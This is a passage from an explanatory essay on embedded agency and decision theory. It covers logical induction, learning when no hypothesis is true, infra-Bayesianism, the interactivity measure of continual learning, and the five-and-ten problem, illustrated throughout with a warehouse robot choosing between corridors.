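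"Logical Induction" treats the agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement $\phi$ is worth 1 dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ the agent sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1, which is also the probability it assigns to $\phi$, and will buy or sell shares at that price. As the days pass, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a rule that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump, and the time needed to compute them can grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

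A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A value is possible if it doesn't contradict the statements proved so far. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call an agent whose prices meet this criterion a logical inductor.

Suppose the agent keeps pricing statements of the form "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" at 30 cents. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells shares in these statements makes an average profit of 20 cents on each. No trader can keep profiting from a logical inductor this way forever, so its prices must approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. Similarly, if the price of one statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. Garrabrant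 and colleagues use this idea to prove that every price converges. They also prove that the final prices obey the laws of probability.

The prices can even handle self-reference. For example, there could be a statement for each day that its own price that day is below 50 cents. If the price were regularly well below 50 cents, the statements would be true and buyers would profit. If it were regularly well above, sellers would profit. The price therefore has to approach 50 cents. The mapmaker can't choose a value in between like this, because the map has to show the road either to the east or not.

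*Logical Induction* (2016) shows that every theorem prover has a logical inductor whose prices a program can compute. Roughly, for any trader, the program can find prices at which that trader would not trade. Each day, it combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader would not trade.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this a partial solution. The criterion rules out unlimited profits for the traders over unlimited time, but the agent may lose money to them for a long while. The robot can't infer from convergence how good its probabilities will be in the half second before it reaches a junction. The program also has to run the traders and search for suitable prices, which takes more computation than the robot is likely to have.

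### Coarser models and the problem of translation

The robot can also avoid most of the calculation by using a model with less detail. People predict what will happen to tables and chairs without tracking atoms, and the corridor model predicts deliveries with only two conditions, clear and blocked. But states that look the same in the coarse model may have different futures.

Suppose the short corridor is clear when the robot looks. In a quarter of such cases a forklift is approaching, and the corridor has only a 20% chance of still being clear when the robot gets there. Otherwise it is certain to be clear. The coarse model leaves out the forklift and predicts the average:

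$$0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.8$$

The robot therefore always takes the short corridor, which is worth 9.62 on average. With a finer model that tracks the forklift, the robot would take the long corridor in a quarter of cases and average $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 9 = 9.75$, a gain of 0.13 per trip. But if running the finer model takes a whole step, discounting reduces the 9.75 to about 8.78, and the robot does better with the coarse model.

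An agent with several models has to decide when the extra detail is worth the time. MIRI adds that a concept in one model may have no exact counterpart in another. If a pallet narrows the aisle to 80 centimetres, an empty robot can pass but one carrying a wide box can't. A model that tracks widths therefore has no single condition that corresponds to "blocked" in a coarser model, and the robot needs a rule for translating between them. When the models contradict each other, the cause may be a harmless approximation in the coarse one or a serious mistake in either. None of the coarse models is exactly true, so a robot that learns by choosing among them can't assume that its hypotheses include the true world.

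Translation matters most when it affects the agent's goals. The robot's reward depends on delivering boxes, but a model of the warehouse as a collection of atoms has no variable for a box or a delivery. To use that model, the robot would need a way to identify which arrangements of atoms count as a delivered box. MIRI uses the term "ontological crisis" for the general problem of an agent valuing something that is missing from its better model. People seem to cope with this fairly well. They still care about their friends after learning that friends are made of atoms. MIRI suggests this is because human values are defined in high-level models, which can survive a change in physical theory.

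## Learning when the true world is not among the hypotheses

A robot that chooses among coarse models of its warehouse has no hypothesis that is exactly true. Bayes' rule still gives it a posterior after every observation, but most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero.

### What realizability secures

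Suppose an agent watches a coin. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the chance of heads never changes, and at first it considers every value of that chance equally likely. After $n$ flips with $s$ heads, Bayes' rule gives heads on the next flip a probability of

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. After 7 heads in 10 flips it gives 8/12, or about 0.67. If the coin fits the agent's assumptions, the formula converges to the true chance of heads. (With infinitely many possible values, no single one has a prior above zero, but the prior covers every range of values, which is enough here.)

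Bayesian predictions also converge in other realizable settings. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites the general result, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions, which applies as long as the agent keeps to one policy.

An agent can't guarantee realizability by treating every environment as possible, because the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory imply that it must rule some out. It also can't work out everything that an exact model of its own world implies, a problem that *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls "irreflexivity".

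### A bound that needs no true hypothesis

One guarantee about log loss holds even if every hypothesis is false. Log loss penalises an agent by $-\log_2 p$ bits when an event it gave probability $p$ happens. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and about 0.15 bits for 0.9.

Let $e$ be the whole sequence of observations so far. A Bayesian agent's probability for $e$ is an average over its hypotheses, weighted by their priors, so it is at least as large as any single term in that average:

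$$P(e) = \sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(e \mid h') \;\ge\; P(h)\,P(e \mid h)$$

Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

$$-\log_2 P(e) \;\le\; -\log_2 P(e \mid h) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(h)}$$

The left side is the agent's total log loss, since the probabilities of successive observations multiply and their logarithms add. The first term on the right is the total loss from using hypothesis $h$ alone from the start. The agent's loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the log of one over that hypothesis's prior. For a prior of 1 in 1,000, the excess is at most about 10 bits, which averages to at most about a thousandth of a bit per trip over 10,000 trips through the warehouse.

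Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the agent's current trust in each. Whenever an expert predicts better than the agent, the agent trusts that expert more, and ends up copying it before losing more than the bound allows. But if all the experts are bad, copying the best one may not help much.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses about a coin. Under one, the probability of heads is 0.25, and under the other it is 0.75. The agent considers them equally likely at first. In fact the coin is fair.

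Each head is three times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 3. Each tail divides them by 3. If $S$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the odds are

$$\frac{P(0.75 \mid e)}{P(0.25 \mid e)} = 3^{S}$$

When there have been four more heads than tails, the odds are 81 to 1 in favor of the second hypothesis. The agent is then almost 99% sure of that hypothesis and gives heads a probability of 0.74 on the next flip. If later flips produce four more tails than heads, the odds return to even. Another surplus of four tails makes the odds 81 to 1 against the second hypothesis.

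With a fair coin, $S$ is a random walk. With probability 1, it keeps returning to zero and eventually passes every level in both directions, so the posterior swings forever. The agent is also more likely to be overconfident after more flips. The chance that one side leads by at least four is 76% after 100 flips and almost 98% after 10,000.

Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2, so by the log-loss bound the agent's total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than 1 bit. But each hypothesis loses about 1.21 bits per flip on average, while someone who knew the coin was fair would lose 1 bit.

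The endless swings depend on the exact tie between the two hypotheses. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the surplus of heads would grow steadily and the agent would settle on 0.75. Its beliefs would look much more reliable, but they would still be wrong because the true probability is 0.6.

### Averages, hidden variables and causes

Demski and Garrabrant list several other things that can go wrong without realizability, including calibration. An agent is calibrated if events it gives a 75% probability happen about 75% of the time. The agent with the coin often gives one side a probability of nearly 75%, but that side comes up half the time.

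Estimates of averages can be wrong by any amount. If every hypothesis puts the average length of a traffic jam at ten minutes, no number of three-hour jams will change the robot's estimate.

Estimates of hidden variables can be wrong too. Suppose one supplier's lorries cause all the blockages, but the robot's hypotheses allow only for quiet and busy aisles. The robot may become sure that an aisle is busy when it is empty except on delivery days. It may also infer the wrong causes. If the lorries always block aisle 3 and then aisle 4, a robot with no hypothesis about lorries might conclude that a blockage in aisle 3 causes one in aisle 4, and waste time clearing aisle 3 to keep aisle 4 open.

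### Why AIXI's actions need realizability

Under AIXI's Solomonoff prior, a program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$. By the bound above, AIXI's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the length of the predictor's program in bits, even if the world is not computable. Demski and Garrabrant therefore argue that one shouldn't necessarily think of AIXI as assuming a computable world.

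They know of no comparable guarantee for AIXI's actions. They describe two optimality results. In the first, AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward when the environment is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, but this is little more than AIXI's definition. The second covers a modified AIXI that uses Thompson sampling. This agent picks an environment at random according to its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. In any environment that behaves like a Turing machine with access to coin flips, its performance approaches the best possible in the long run.

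Both results assume realizability. Thompson sampling relies on the true environment having some posterior probability, so that the agent keeps trying the best policy. If the true environment is not among the hypotheses, the agent may have no reason to try that policy.

A low log loss can't make up for the true world's absence from the agent's hypotheses. The loss covers only the observations the agent receives, and it doesn't measure how much harm a wrong prediction does. A robot that gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000 incurs a loss of about 10 bits when the event happens, whether the event is a lamp flickering or a shelf falling on the robot.

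Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI performs well without realizability. Their main objection is that AIXI explains rational behaviour only in terms of an agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about, not that the world might be uncomputable.

### When a wrong model is good enough

A false hypothesis does no harm if it leads to the right decisions. The warehouse robot chooses correctly between its corridors as long as its estimate is on the same side of 0.47 as the true value. Suppose someone offers the agent with the coin a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the next flip is heads. At 80 cents the agent always refuses, because its probability for heads never exceeds 0.75, and refusing is correct. At 60 cents, however, it buys whenever it has seen more heads than tails, and loses an average of 10 cents per ticket.

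How much a false assumption matters also depends on the world. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies Laplace's rule to two sequences that break its assumptions. In the first, heads and tails alternate. The rule settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation available to an agent that believes in independent flips. In the second, each run is twice as long as the one before: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of every run of heads, the rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3, just before a longer run of tails. It slowly corrects its estimate during each run, then is wrong for longer in the next.

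A reader commenting on the same essay doubts that a learner always needs to be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and lines and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. No one knows an efficient way to compute either number for every network. But a learner can find out which of the two functions it is by submitting a network of 50 points that are all joined to one another. The first function returns 50 and the second returns 1.

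Someone replying in the same discussion accepts the example but considers it contrived. They argue that a practical hypothesis class would have to be broad, because the designer doesn't know most of what the agent will need to learn. They find it hard to believe that such a class could be feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the universe.

### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, changes what counts as a hypothesis. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that ordinary Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. All their hypotheses are simple enough to compute, so they assign probability 1 to the world being that simple.

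An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world undescribed. For each policy, it gives a set of probability distributions over what might happen, whereas an ordinary hypothesis gives only one. This set, called a credal set, includes its own boundary and is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The agent doesn't consider any member more likely than another. This kind of uncertainty, which can't be expressed in probabilities, is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

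If $K(\pi)$ is the set for policy $\pi$ and $r$ is the total reward, the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in K(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]$$

It works out the lowest expected reward that each policy could have, and picks the policy for which this is highest.

The coarse corridor model leaves out approaching forklifts, each of which cuts the chance that the short corridor stays clear from 100% to 20%. A Bayesian robot that expects a forklift a quarter of the time uses the average, 80%, and takes the short corridor, which it values at 9.62. An infra-Bayesian robot that makes no assumption about how often forklifts come considers the whole range from 20% to 100%. In the worst case the short corridor is worth $8.1 + 1.9 \times 0.2 = 8.48$, so this robot takes the long one, which is worth 9. If forklifts do come a quarter of the time, it averages 0.62 less per trip than the Bayesian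 robot. If they start coming every time, the Bayesian robot averages 0.52 less per trip until it learns the new rate.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of posts by Brittany Gelb, covers models of this kind, in which an agent merges similar states, stays agnostic about the details, and still has guarantees for the full environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes a class of even vaguer hypotheses. Each gives a single recommended action for each state and a minimum for how well that action will turn out on average, but doesn't constrain the results of any other action.

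The agent can put an ordinary prior over many hypotheses of this kind and learn which ones fit. It no longer needs an exact description of the true environment, as long as one of the sets contains that environment. A set that contains every possible distribution always meets this condition but is useless. With a range from 0% to 100%, the short corridor's worst case is 8.1, and the robot would avoid it whatever the forklifts did. The designer still has to find hypotheses that are both true and narrow enough to help.

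*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the benefit with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A powerful predictor, Omega, chooses which question to ask. The other player can refuse to bet, or can answer and win 1.10 dollars if right and lose 1 dollar if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with whether his answer is right. He gives himself a 50% chance and accepts. But he has only a 25% chance of being right about both questions, and whenever he is wrong about one, Omega asks that one. His average result is

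$$0.25 \times 1.10 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.475$$

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Her credal set includes the distribution in which Omega asks her a question she gets wrong whenever such a question exists. In that worst case, betting would lose her 47.5 cents on average, as it does Bob, so she refuses to bet. Bob could also avoid the loss by adding a hypothesis that his answers are somehow linked to Omega's choice of question. The essay accepts this but calls it an odd causal structure to have to believe in.

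### Keeping to a plan

Bayes' rule needs a replacement too, because updating each distribution separately can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a robot considers two distributions, X and Y, and all their mixtures. A lamp will show red or green, each with probability 1/2. The robot's reward depends on the lamp's color and, if the lamp is green, on which way the robot turns.

| Lamp and action | Reward under X | Reward under Y |
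|---|---|---|
| Red, either way | 10 | 0 |
| Green, left | 2 | 8 |
| Green, right | 5 | 5 |

Before it sees the lamp, the robot can plan to turn left on green. This is worth 6 on average under X and 4 under Y, so its worst case is 4. Planning to turn right on green is worth 7.5 under X and 2.5 under Y, so its worst case is 2.5. The robot should therefore plan to turn left. But if it sees green and then considers only what can still happen, turning left has a worst case of 2 and turning right has one of 5. It would then turn right, even though its plan already accounted for seeing green.

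The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping a record of the branches that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, represent each member of the set as a distribution $\mu$ with a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. Its value for a reward function $f$ is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b$$

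When the lamp turns green, the scale drops to 1/2, and the expected reward from the red branch goes into the offset, which becomes 5 for X and 0 for Y. Turning left is still worth $0.5 \times 2 + 5 = 6$ under X and $0.5 \times 8 + 0 = 4$ under Y, so the robot keeps to its plan. If every set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

### What the worst case guarantees

The main guarantees concern regret, the reward that an agent misses because it has to learn about its environment. Researchers often study regret in multi-armed bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" and each arm has an unknown distribution of rewards. The regret after $N$ rounds is $N$ times the average reward of the best arm, minus the expected total that the agent collects. A standard algorithm, UCB, always picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. If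 the optimism is justified, the agent earns a good reward, and if it isn't, the agent soon finds out. With $A$ arms and rewards between −1 and 1, UCB's regret is at most

$$8\sqrt{A N \ln N} + 3A$$

For two arms, this allows an average regret of 0.34 per round over 10,000 rounds, but only 0.04 over a million.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives each arm a credal set instead of a single distribution. In every round, an adversary can choose any distribution from the chosen arm's set. Kosoy measures regret against the best worst case,

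$$V = \max_{x}\, \min_{\mu \in K(x)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]$$

where $K(x)$ is the set for arm $x$. The agent doesn't know these sets at the start. For a family of problems loosely analogous to bandits with linear rewards, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{N}$. Its average reward therefore approaches $V$ or does better, even if the process that generates the rewards is too complicated for the agent to represent, as long as that process stays within the sets. The guarantee is only as good as $V$, which for the robot with the forklifts is 9.

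Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents, as one would expect of an agent that plans for the worst case. It handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no states, so it is far from being able to plan a route through a warehouse.

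### The big world hypothesis

An infra-Bayesian agent still tries to learn which of its hypotheses are correct. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis suggests that a small agent should keep adapting instead. In an earlier version, published when Javed gave a talk on the idea (Amii, 2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent can't represent the best policy or value function.

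The coin with doubling runs shows how this can help. An agent that always bets on the side Laplace's rule favours is wrong for about the first third of every run, however long it has been learning. An agent that remembers only the last flip, and bets that the next will match it, makes one mistake per run. In the first 1,023 flips it makes nine mistakes, while the first agent makes more than 300. A larger agent could learn the doubling rule itself and stop making mistakes. The rule never changes, but an agent too small to represent it has to treat the coin as if its behaviour kept changing.

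Javed and Sutton doubt that faster computers will solve the problem, partly because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts their view with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, training in ever better simulations could teach an agent how the real world works, and it might need no further learning once deployed there. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a representation could contain everything that most tasks require and still leave out most of the world.

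Sutton and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

### An agent made of cells

Lewandowski and colleagues object that the limits experimenters usually place on an agent's memory or network are arbitrary and prevent experimenters from improving the agent by making it larger. They want a limit that follows from the agent's place inside its environment and so applies to an agent of any size.

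Lewandowski and colleagues consider environments that are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation, and local, meaning every cell follows the same rule and depends only on nearby cells. Such environments exist, since the Game of Life has both properties, though Lewandowski and colleagues don't propose to program an agent in it.

An agent in this setting consists of input cells $X$, output cells $Y$ and cells $\Theta$ that hold its internal state. One step of the agent may take $k$ steps of the environment. The agent has a clean interface if

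$$b^{k}(\Theta) = X$$

where $b^k(\Theta)$ contains all the outside cells that can affect the internal state within $k$ steps. This is the exact form of the condition under which the agent counts as a policy with memory in a partially observable MDP, and it becomes more demanding as the agent gets slower. In the Game of Life, influence travels one cell per step. If the internal state fills a square of 100 by 100 cells and $k = 1$, the inputs must include all 404 cells around the square. If $k = 10$, they must include a band ten cells wide, which contains 4,400 cells.

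The agent's capacity is limited because it has a finite number of cells. It therefore has a finite number of states, which makes it a finite-state machine. The environment is infinite and can run any Turing machine, including ones that use an unlimited amount of tape. The agent therefore can't produce some patterns of inputs and outputs. For example, an agent with eight internal states and constant input must return to an earlier state within eight steps, so it can't produce a cycle of nine different actions. Adding cells gives the agent more states, but the number is still finite, so there are still patterns it can't produce.

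Lewandowski and colleagues mention two further limits. An agent needs some minimum number of cells, so it can't sense and act on the world in arbitrarily fine detail. And if each of the agent's steps takes several environment steps, the world changes while the agent computes.

These results show that every agent in such a world is too small for some task, but not necessarily for its own. An agent that only has to switch one cell on and off would have more than enough capacity. The proof also relies on an infinite environment, although in a finite one the agent would still have fewer states than the environment as a whole.

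### Interactivity

To find a goal for which no agent is ever large enough, Lewandowski and colleagues define a quantity called interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity $\mathbb{K}(x \mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$ and then stops. An agent's behaviour consists of its inputs and outputs, and its interactivity is

$$\mathbb{I} = \mathbb{K}(\text{future behaviour}) - \mathbb{K}(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

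An agent's interactivity is high when its future is complicated but its past reveals most of that future. It is low for an agent that outputs only zeros, because a short program can produce its future, and for an agent that flips coins, because its past doesn't help to predict its future.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity $C$:

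$$\alpha C - O(1) \;<\; \max \mathbb{I} \;\le\; C + O(1)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the agent. The upper limit holds because an agent can't produce behaviour more complex than its capacity allows. An agent can reach the lower limit by using part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search possible futures for the one with the best score. An agent that seeks interactivity can therefore always benefit from more capacity.

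They also propose that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, a claim they admit is speculative. A machine that endlessly repeats a stored list of 1,000 random binary digits would score about 1,000 bits, though few people would call it adaptive. It scores this high because a short program can compute its future output from its past output, but no short program could do so without that past.

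No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so a practical agent has to approximate it. Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour, and it compares two copies. One copy stays frozen while the other keeps learning. The agent's interactivity is then

$$\hat{\mathbb{I}} = \sum_{k} \Big[\, \delta_k^2(\text{frozen}) - \delta_k^2(\text{learning}) \,\Big]$$

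where $\delta_k$ is a copy's error at step $k$. If the frozen copy's squared errors add up to 12 and the learning copy's add up to 3, the score is 9. To score well, the agent has to seek experiences that it can't predict yet but can quickly learn to predict.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, its behaviour becomes regular, so the predictor can learn it completely and has nothing left to improve. The goal rewards learning directly, so the result is close to true by definition, and it doesn't imply that a robot with the goal of delivering boxes must also learn forever.

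### Linear and nonlinear networks

Lewandowski and colleagues then used interactivity to test learning algorithms. There was no outside environment, so the agent received only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chose the next one. At every step, the policy planned ten actions ahead, computed the plan's interactivity, and adjusted its network slightly to increase that interactivity. It then acted, and the predictor learned from the result.

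The predictor was always a linear function, and the policy was either a deep linear network or a deep ReLU network. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, so it can only represent linear functions, however many layers it has. A ReLU network also replaces negative numbers with zero between the layers, which allows it to represent far more functions.

The ReLU policy used the more flexible network but did worse. Its interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The deep linear policy sustained its interactivity. Its actions formed waves that changed over time, so a fixed linear predictor could follow them briefly, but following them for long required continued learning. Widening the linear network helped slightly, while deepening it helped much more but also made its interactivity fluctuate more.

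This doesn't show that linear networks are better at continual learning in general. None of the networks had more than four layers, but the policy's training method had to trace the effects of each adjustment through all ten planned actions, which made a four-layer network behave like one with 40 layers. Training through so many layers is often unstable, and Lewandowski and colleagues say this instability could partly explain the difference. The computation the method requires also rises steeply with depth and the length of the plan, which makes larger tests difficult.

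The experiments also leave out everything beyond the agent's own actions. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest adding interactivity as an extra reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, where it might encourage an agent to explore. To compute interactivity in that setting, the agent would have to learn either a model of its environment or a value function that estimates interactivity directly.

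## Choosing an action when the model also predicts the choice

The warehouse robot takes the short corridor because its model values that route at 9.62 and the long corridor at 9. The 9 is the value of an action the robot won't take. Every planner needs values for the actions it rejects, since it finds the best action by comparing it with the others. The corridor model provides these values easily because it treats the action as a free input.

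Now suppose the robot's model of the warehouse includes the robot's own program. The robot can then work out that it will take the short corridor, just as it works out where a forklift will go, and the long corridor gets a probability of zero. Let $A$ be the event that the robot takes the long corridor and $B$ the event that it delivers the box. The usual formula for the probability of $B$ given $A$ now fails:

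$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code can't avoid this problem, because it is certain of everything that follows from what it knows, including its next action. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent with limited computing power may have the same problem. A division by zero is easy to notice, but in their main example the agent gets a definite answer that is bad.

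### The five-and-ten problem

The example uses the agent program $A$ and universe program $U$ that refer to each other through quining. $U$ returns whichever amount $A$ returns, 5 or 10, and the agent wants this to be as much as possible. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form

> if $A$ returns 5 then $U$ returns $x$, and if $A$ returns 10 then $U$ returns $y$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with $x$ greater than $y$, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. This looks sensible, because the agent takes the five dollars only if it has proved that the five is worth more. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five.

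One reason is that, in logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. So for an agent that returns 5, the statement "if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0" is true.

The other reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a statement $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove $P$ itself. With $\square$ for "it is provable that",

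$$\square(\square P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \square P$$

Let $P$ be the statement "if $A$ returns 5 then $U$ returns 5, and if $A$ returns 10 then $U$ returns 0". The agent reaches its choice as follows:

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. Then the agent finds the proof, given enough time.
2. In $P$, $x$ is 5 and $y$ is 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The universe program then returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
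4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
5. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, it is true. This reasoning uses only the source code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can carry it out.
6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Each step is valid, and everything the agent proves is true. The agent can also prove that if it returns 10, the universe returns 10, since this follows directly from the universe program. This doesn't contradict its proof that returning 10 yields nothing, because together the two conclusions imply only that the agent doesn't return 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of $P$ "spurious". The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that the ten yields nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the ten.

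### What the result depends on

The agent takes the five because it returns 5 when it finds a proof and defaults to 10 when it doesn't. The argument also needs a long search, so an agent that stopped searching early would make the better choice and take the ten.

One could remove the default by having the agent search for any proof of what both actions lead to and take the action that is better according to that proof. Its choice then depends on the search order. If it tries short proofs first, it returns 10, because it is very easy to prove that returning 5 yields 5 and returning 10 yields 10. But if someone replaces the universe program with a more complicated one that provably does the same thing, a genuine proof must cover the added complications. A spurious proof can bypass them and stay short, so the agent finds it first.

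Adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same reasoning can still apply within that 95%. Uncertainty about the hardware avoids the division by zero, but the resulting value can be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. In the warehouse, suppose a forklift now approaches on every trip, so the short corridor is worth only 8.48 and the long one 9. The robot is sure that it takes the short corridor unless its processor is damaged, and a damaged robot delivers only half its boxes. Taking the long corridor would therefore imply damage, so the robot calculates an expected reward of $0.5 \times 9 = 4.5$ for it. It keeps taking the short corridor and never discovers that it could earn 9 in the long one.

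People have absurd thoughts of this kind too. Someone who knows that they will take the ten dollars might imagine taking the five and think, "I'd have to be blind!" This does no harm, because the five still looks like the worse choice. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option, and the agent can't correct it. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody can yet explain how an agent that is part of the world works out the consequences of its actions, even when it knows everything and only has to pick the larger sum of money. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will fail in this way.

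### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have two well-known theories of how to value an action. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*, treats the action as a piece of evidence. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. Let $s$ be some fact that the action doesn't affect, and let $u(e)$ be the value of result $e$. The two theories give action $a$ the values

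$$V_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \sum_{e} P(e \mid s, a)\,u(e)$$

$$V_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s) \sum_{e} P(e \mid s, a)\,u(e)$$

The only difference is that evidential decision theory updates the probability of $s$ on the action and causal decision theory doesn't.

Everitt and colleagues, who extended both theories to agents that act many times, discuss the toxoplasmosis problem, in which wanting to pet a kitten is a sign of having a harmful parasite, but petting it doesn't cause the infection. Suppose 10% of people have the parasite, and 80% of them pet the kitten, compared with 20% of everyone else. The chance of having the parasite is then $0.08/0.26$, or about 31%, for someone who pets the kitten, and about 3% for someone who doesn't. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1, and having the parasite has a utility of −10.

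| Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −2.1 | 0 |
| Don't pet it | −0.3 | −1 |

Evidential decision theory recommends leaving the kitten alone, although this does nothing to remove the parasite. Causal decision theory recommends petting it.

Evidential decision theory assigns no value to an action of probability zero, because conditioning on the action gives 0/0. Causal decision theory can assign one if the agent has a causal model that specifies a result for every action, including those it never takes. To use such a model, the agent removes whatever determines its action in the model and sets the action directly. This is called an intervention, usually written $do(a)$. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would replace its own output in the universe program with a free variable. Setting the variable to 5 yields 5 and setting it to 10 yields 10, so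 the agent takes the ten.

An intervention restores dualism at the moment of choice. The model may describe the robot in as much detail as the forklifts, but to choose an action, the robot removes the part of the model that computes its decision and treats the decision as an input from outside. To do this, it has to know where to cut. The universe program uses the agent's output in an obvious place, but a warehouse may also contain a copy of the robot or something else that predicts it, and then it isn't clear whether the intervention should change that too. Another problem is that a program's output is a mathematical fact, so an agent that knows its own program is reasoning about a logical impossibility when it asks what would happen if the program returned something else. According to Demski and Garrabrant, most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't handle this.

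### Occasional random actions

Epsilon-exploration also avoids the division by zero. The agent sometimes acts at random, so no action has probability zero. If the robot tosses a coin at the junction on 10% of trips, it takes the long corridor on 5% of all trips and can learn that corridor's value from experience. When the short corridor is better by 0.62, the robot loses an average of about 0.03 per trip for as long as it explores.

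The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory actions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent this prediction is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

Exploration has a more serious problem when others respond to the kind of agent it is. In an example by Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals at random, the theft might go well, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or might not think a one-off lapse deserves punishment. The agent would then learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if it normally stole, the interviewer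 would see this and not hire it. Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes that action as a rule.

### Learning only from percepts

An agent that predicts its own actions also has to decide whether to learn from them. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, argues that it shouldn't. His agent's hypotheses are programs that generate entire histories, so each one predicts both the agent's actions and the world's responses. After $t$ steps, the weight of program $p$ is proportional to

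$$w(p) \prod_{k=1}^{t} \nu_p(o_k \mid a_1o_1 \ldots a_{k-1}o_{k-1}a_k)$$

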